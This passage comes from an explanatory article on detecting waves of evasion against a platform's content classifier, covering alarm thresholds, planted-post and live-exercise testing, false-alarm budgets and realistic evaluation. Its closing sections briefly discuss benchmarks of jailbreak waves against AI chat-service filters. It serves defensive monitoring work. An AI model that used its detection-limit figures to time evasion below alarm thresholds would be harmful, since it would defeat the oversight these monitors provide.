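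The best method detected 54% of the outbreaks, and the others detected 34% to 45%. The best method found 85% of outbreaks where hospitals normally recorded 2 cases a day, but only 28% where they recorded 60. This supports splitting a platform's traffic into segments, which have lower background counts. However, the methods mainly caught sudden surges that a person looking at a chart might have noticed anyway.

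Jackson and colleagues set a fixed alert rate instead of a fixed false-alarm rate because the real counts probably included some genuine outbreaks. A platform's logs may likewise include waves of evasion that nobody found.

The invented platform can plant posts in its logs in the same way. In the language with 50,000 posts a day, the near-threshold band usually holds 200 posts. If that count is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate goes off at 340 posts.

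| Planted posts a day | Chance of an alarm on the first day | Chance within three days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19% |
| 100 | 25% | 58% |
| 150 | 57% | 92% |
| 200 | 84% | nearly 100% |

The smallest wave this alarm has an 80% chance of catching is about 190 posts a day if the team allows one day for detection, and about 130 a day if it allows three. Each indicator needs its own table. At 0.2 reports a post, for example, 190 scam posts would add only 38 reports to the language's usual 50.

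Planting posts in a log takes almost no effort, so the team can repeat it thousands of times. But it doesn't test whether the live system records scores, sends the alarm to the right person or drops posts along the way. The team needs an occasional live exercise to check these, in which test accounts publish harmless posts at a known rate.

The test posts might offer a free garden gnome, in wording that the platform's classifier scores at about 0.70, and link to a blank page that the platform owns. A senior manager should approve in writing the segment, the dates and the maximum number of posts. Only test accounts should be able to see the posts. One person outside the response team keeps the list of posts, stops the exercise if a real attack begins, and afterwards removes the posts from training data and published statistics. The people on call should know that exercises happen but not when.

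A live exercise can't show whether users would report a scam, because no users see the posts. Staff can file reports at the assumed rate, but this tests only whether the system counts them correctly. A few exercises also can't measure the detection rate precisely. If 16 of 20 exercises set off an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

### The burden of false alarms

Suppose the invented platform checks three indicators in each of 50 segments daily, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. Those 150 checks would produce an average of 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 false alarms a day, or nearly 550 a year. If the checks are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on 78% of days. Labelling 100 posts per false alarm would use, on average, 150 of the platform's 500 daily labels. If a wave is under way on one day in 100, the team will investigate about 150 false alarms for every day with a wave.

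The table compares ways to reduce that burden. It assumes a wave in one segment that raises an indicator by two standard deviations and treats indicators and days as independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Average wait if the wave moves all three indicators | Average wait if it moves only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm at 1% | 1.5 a day | 1.3 days | 2.7 days |
| Stricter limit, 1% ÷ 150 for each check | On 1 day in 100 | 10 days | 29 days |
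| False discovery rate of 10% | On 1 quiet day in 10 | 3 days | 8 days |
| Two indicators agree in a segment | On 1 day in 67 | 3 days | 134 days |

The stricter limit is simple but slow when each day's check stands alone. A CUSUM, which carries evidence forward, loses much less time. According to Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, the best achievable delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms:

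delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ *I*

Here *I* measures how different readings are after the change. For normally distributed readings that shift by *d* standard deviations, *I* = *d*² ÷ 2. Making false alarms 150 times rarer adds ln(150) ÷ 2, or about 2.5 days, to the detection delay for a shift of two standard deviations, and about 10 days for a shift of one.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the day's 150 results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, starting with the smallest. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is less than *k* × 10% ÷ 150, and raises an alarm for the first *k* results. A lone alarm needs a p-value below 0.07%, but if a wave moves 20 indicators, the limit rises to 1.3%. The procedure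 therefore works best against waves that hit many segments at once.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a system raises false alarms at any finite average interval, its worst-case false discovery rate is 100%. This is because when nothing has changed, any alarm is false, however long it takes to arrive. On the invented platform, a 10% limit on the false discovery rate would still produce about ten days with false alarms for every day with a wave, so most alarms would be false.

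Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error rate by the expected length of monitoring. A team that accepts a 10% error rate over an expected 100 days would allow 0.1% a day. If nothing ever changed, it would wait at least 1,000 days on average for its first false alarm. Halme and Koivunen note that methods that instead keep the error rate low indefinitely use limits that rise over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change.

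Requiring two indicators to agree looks best in the table, but this rule misses waves that move only one of them. It would have missed the image scam in the replay table, which set off only the report alarm. The true false-alarm rate will also be higher than one day in 67, because the indicators aren't independent and one faulty release can set off all of them. It is sensible to call someone immediately when two indicators agree, and to let a single indicator trigger a call only when its CUSUM crosses a strict limit. Weaker single alarms can go on a list that someone reads each morning.

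### What published tests leave unproved

In most published tests of these monitors, researchers choose when the data change, as Leong did when replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. Even Leong's "temporal" collection consists of public jailbreaks inserted at a fixed point regardless of date, and Leong does not show that they are newer than the classifier's training data. Leong says the benchmark measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A real campaign is diluted by ordinary traffic, and it often builds up gradually and changes again once the platform responds. Good results on a constructed change therefore show that a monitor can work, but give little indication of how much advance warning it would provide on a real platform.

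Malware research offers a better model. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

- All training data must be older than all test data.
- Harmful and harmless test items must come from the same period.
- The share of harmful items in the test must be close to the real share.

One study tested malware detection on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. A well-known detector called Drebin scored 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, when the years were mixed at random. It scored 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from later years. Using a realistic share of malware in the test matters just as much. A version trained mostly on malware scored 0.39 on a realistic test and 0.80 when malware made up 90% of the test.

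Following the rules isn't enough, though. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that follow all three and cover the same years, and found that five detectors consistently did better on one of them. The researchers trace such gaps to several choices, including which date to assign each app. The creation date can mislead because old malware reappears years later. A single split between training and test data can also produce a good result by chance. The definition of malware may matter too, since one dataset required 15 antivirus programs to flag an app and the other only 4, and apps that more programs flag may be easier to detect.

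When a platform replays past waves, it should date posts by when they went live, set alarm levels using only earlier data, and keep the ordinary volume of harmless posts. It should test on several waves from different months, including some that were hard to confirm. For AI chat services, the ten months of dated jailbreaks from Piet and colleagues are a starting point, though the data are partly simulated and don't include attackers who adapt to the filter.

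Even a careful replay can measure the time to the first alarm but not how much harm a faster response would have prevented, a limit the malware tests share. The attackers in the log were responding to what the platform actually did. If an alarm had led to removals two weeks earlier, they would have changed their posts two weeks earlier, and the rest of the log would look different.

### Checks before the system goes live

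The team should first run the system for two or three months without acting on its alarms automatically. On the invented platform, reasonable conditions for relying on it would be:

- At least one indicator beat the labelled samples in most replays, and the team can explain each miss.
- The team knows the smallest wave each indicator detects in each large segment, and measures it again after every new model version.
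- False alarms during the trial took up no more than a fifth of the labelling budget.
- A small batch of planted posts sets off an alarm every week, so that a broken monitor doesn't pass for a quiet one.
- Missing scores or reports raise an alarm of their own.

The system also depends on people answering its alarms. Jackson and colleagues list the user's response among the factors that determine whether a surveillance system is useful. If the CUSUM goes off at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday, the operators gain 63 hours, enough to publish about 5,250 more scam posts. One named person should be on call at every hour, with a deputy who gets the alarm if the first person hasn't acknowledged it within 30 minutes. The person on call checks the release log within an hour, orders the 100 labels, and decides within four hours, during which the operators publish about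 330 more posts. That person also needs the authority to limit a cluster's reach during those hours without asking anyone. Live exercises should time each of these steps.
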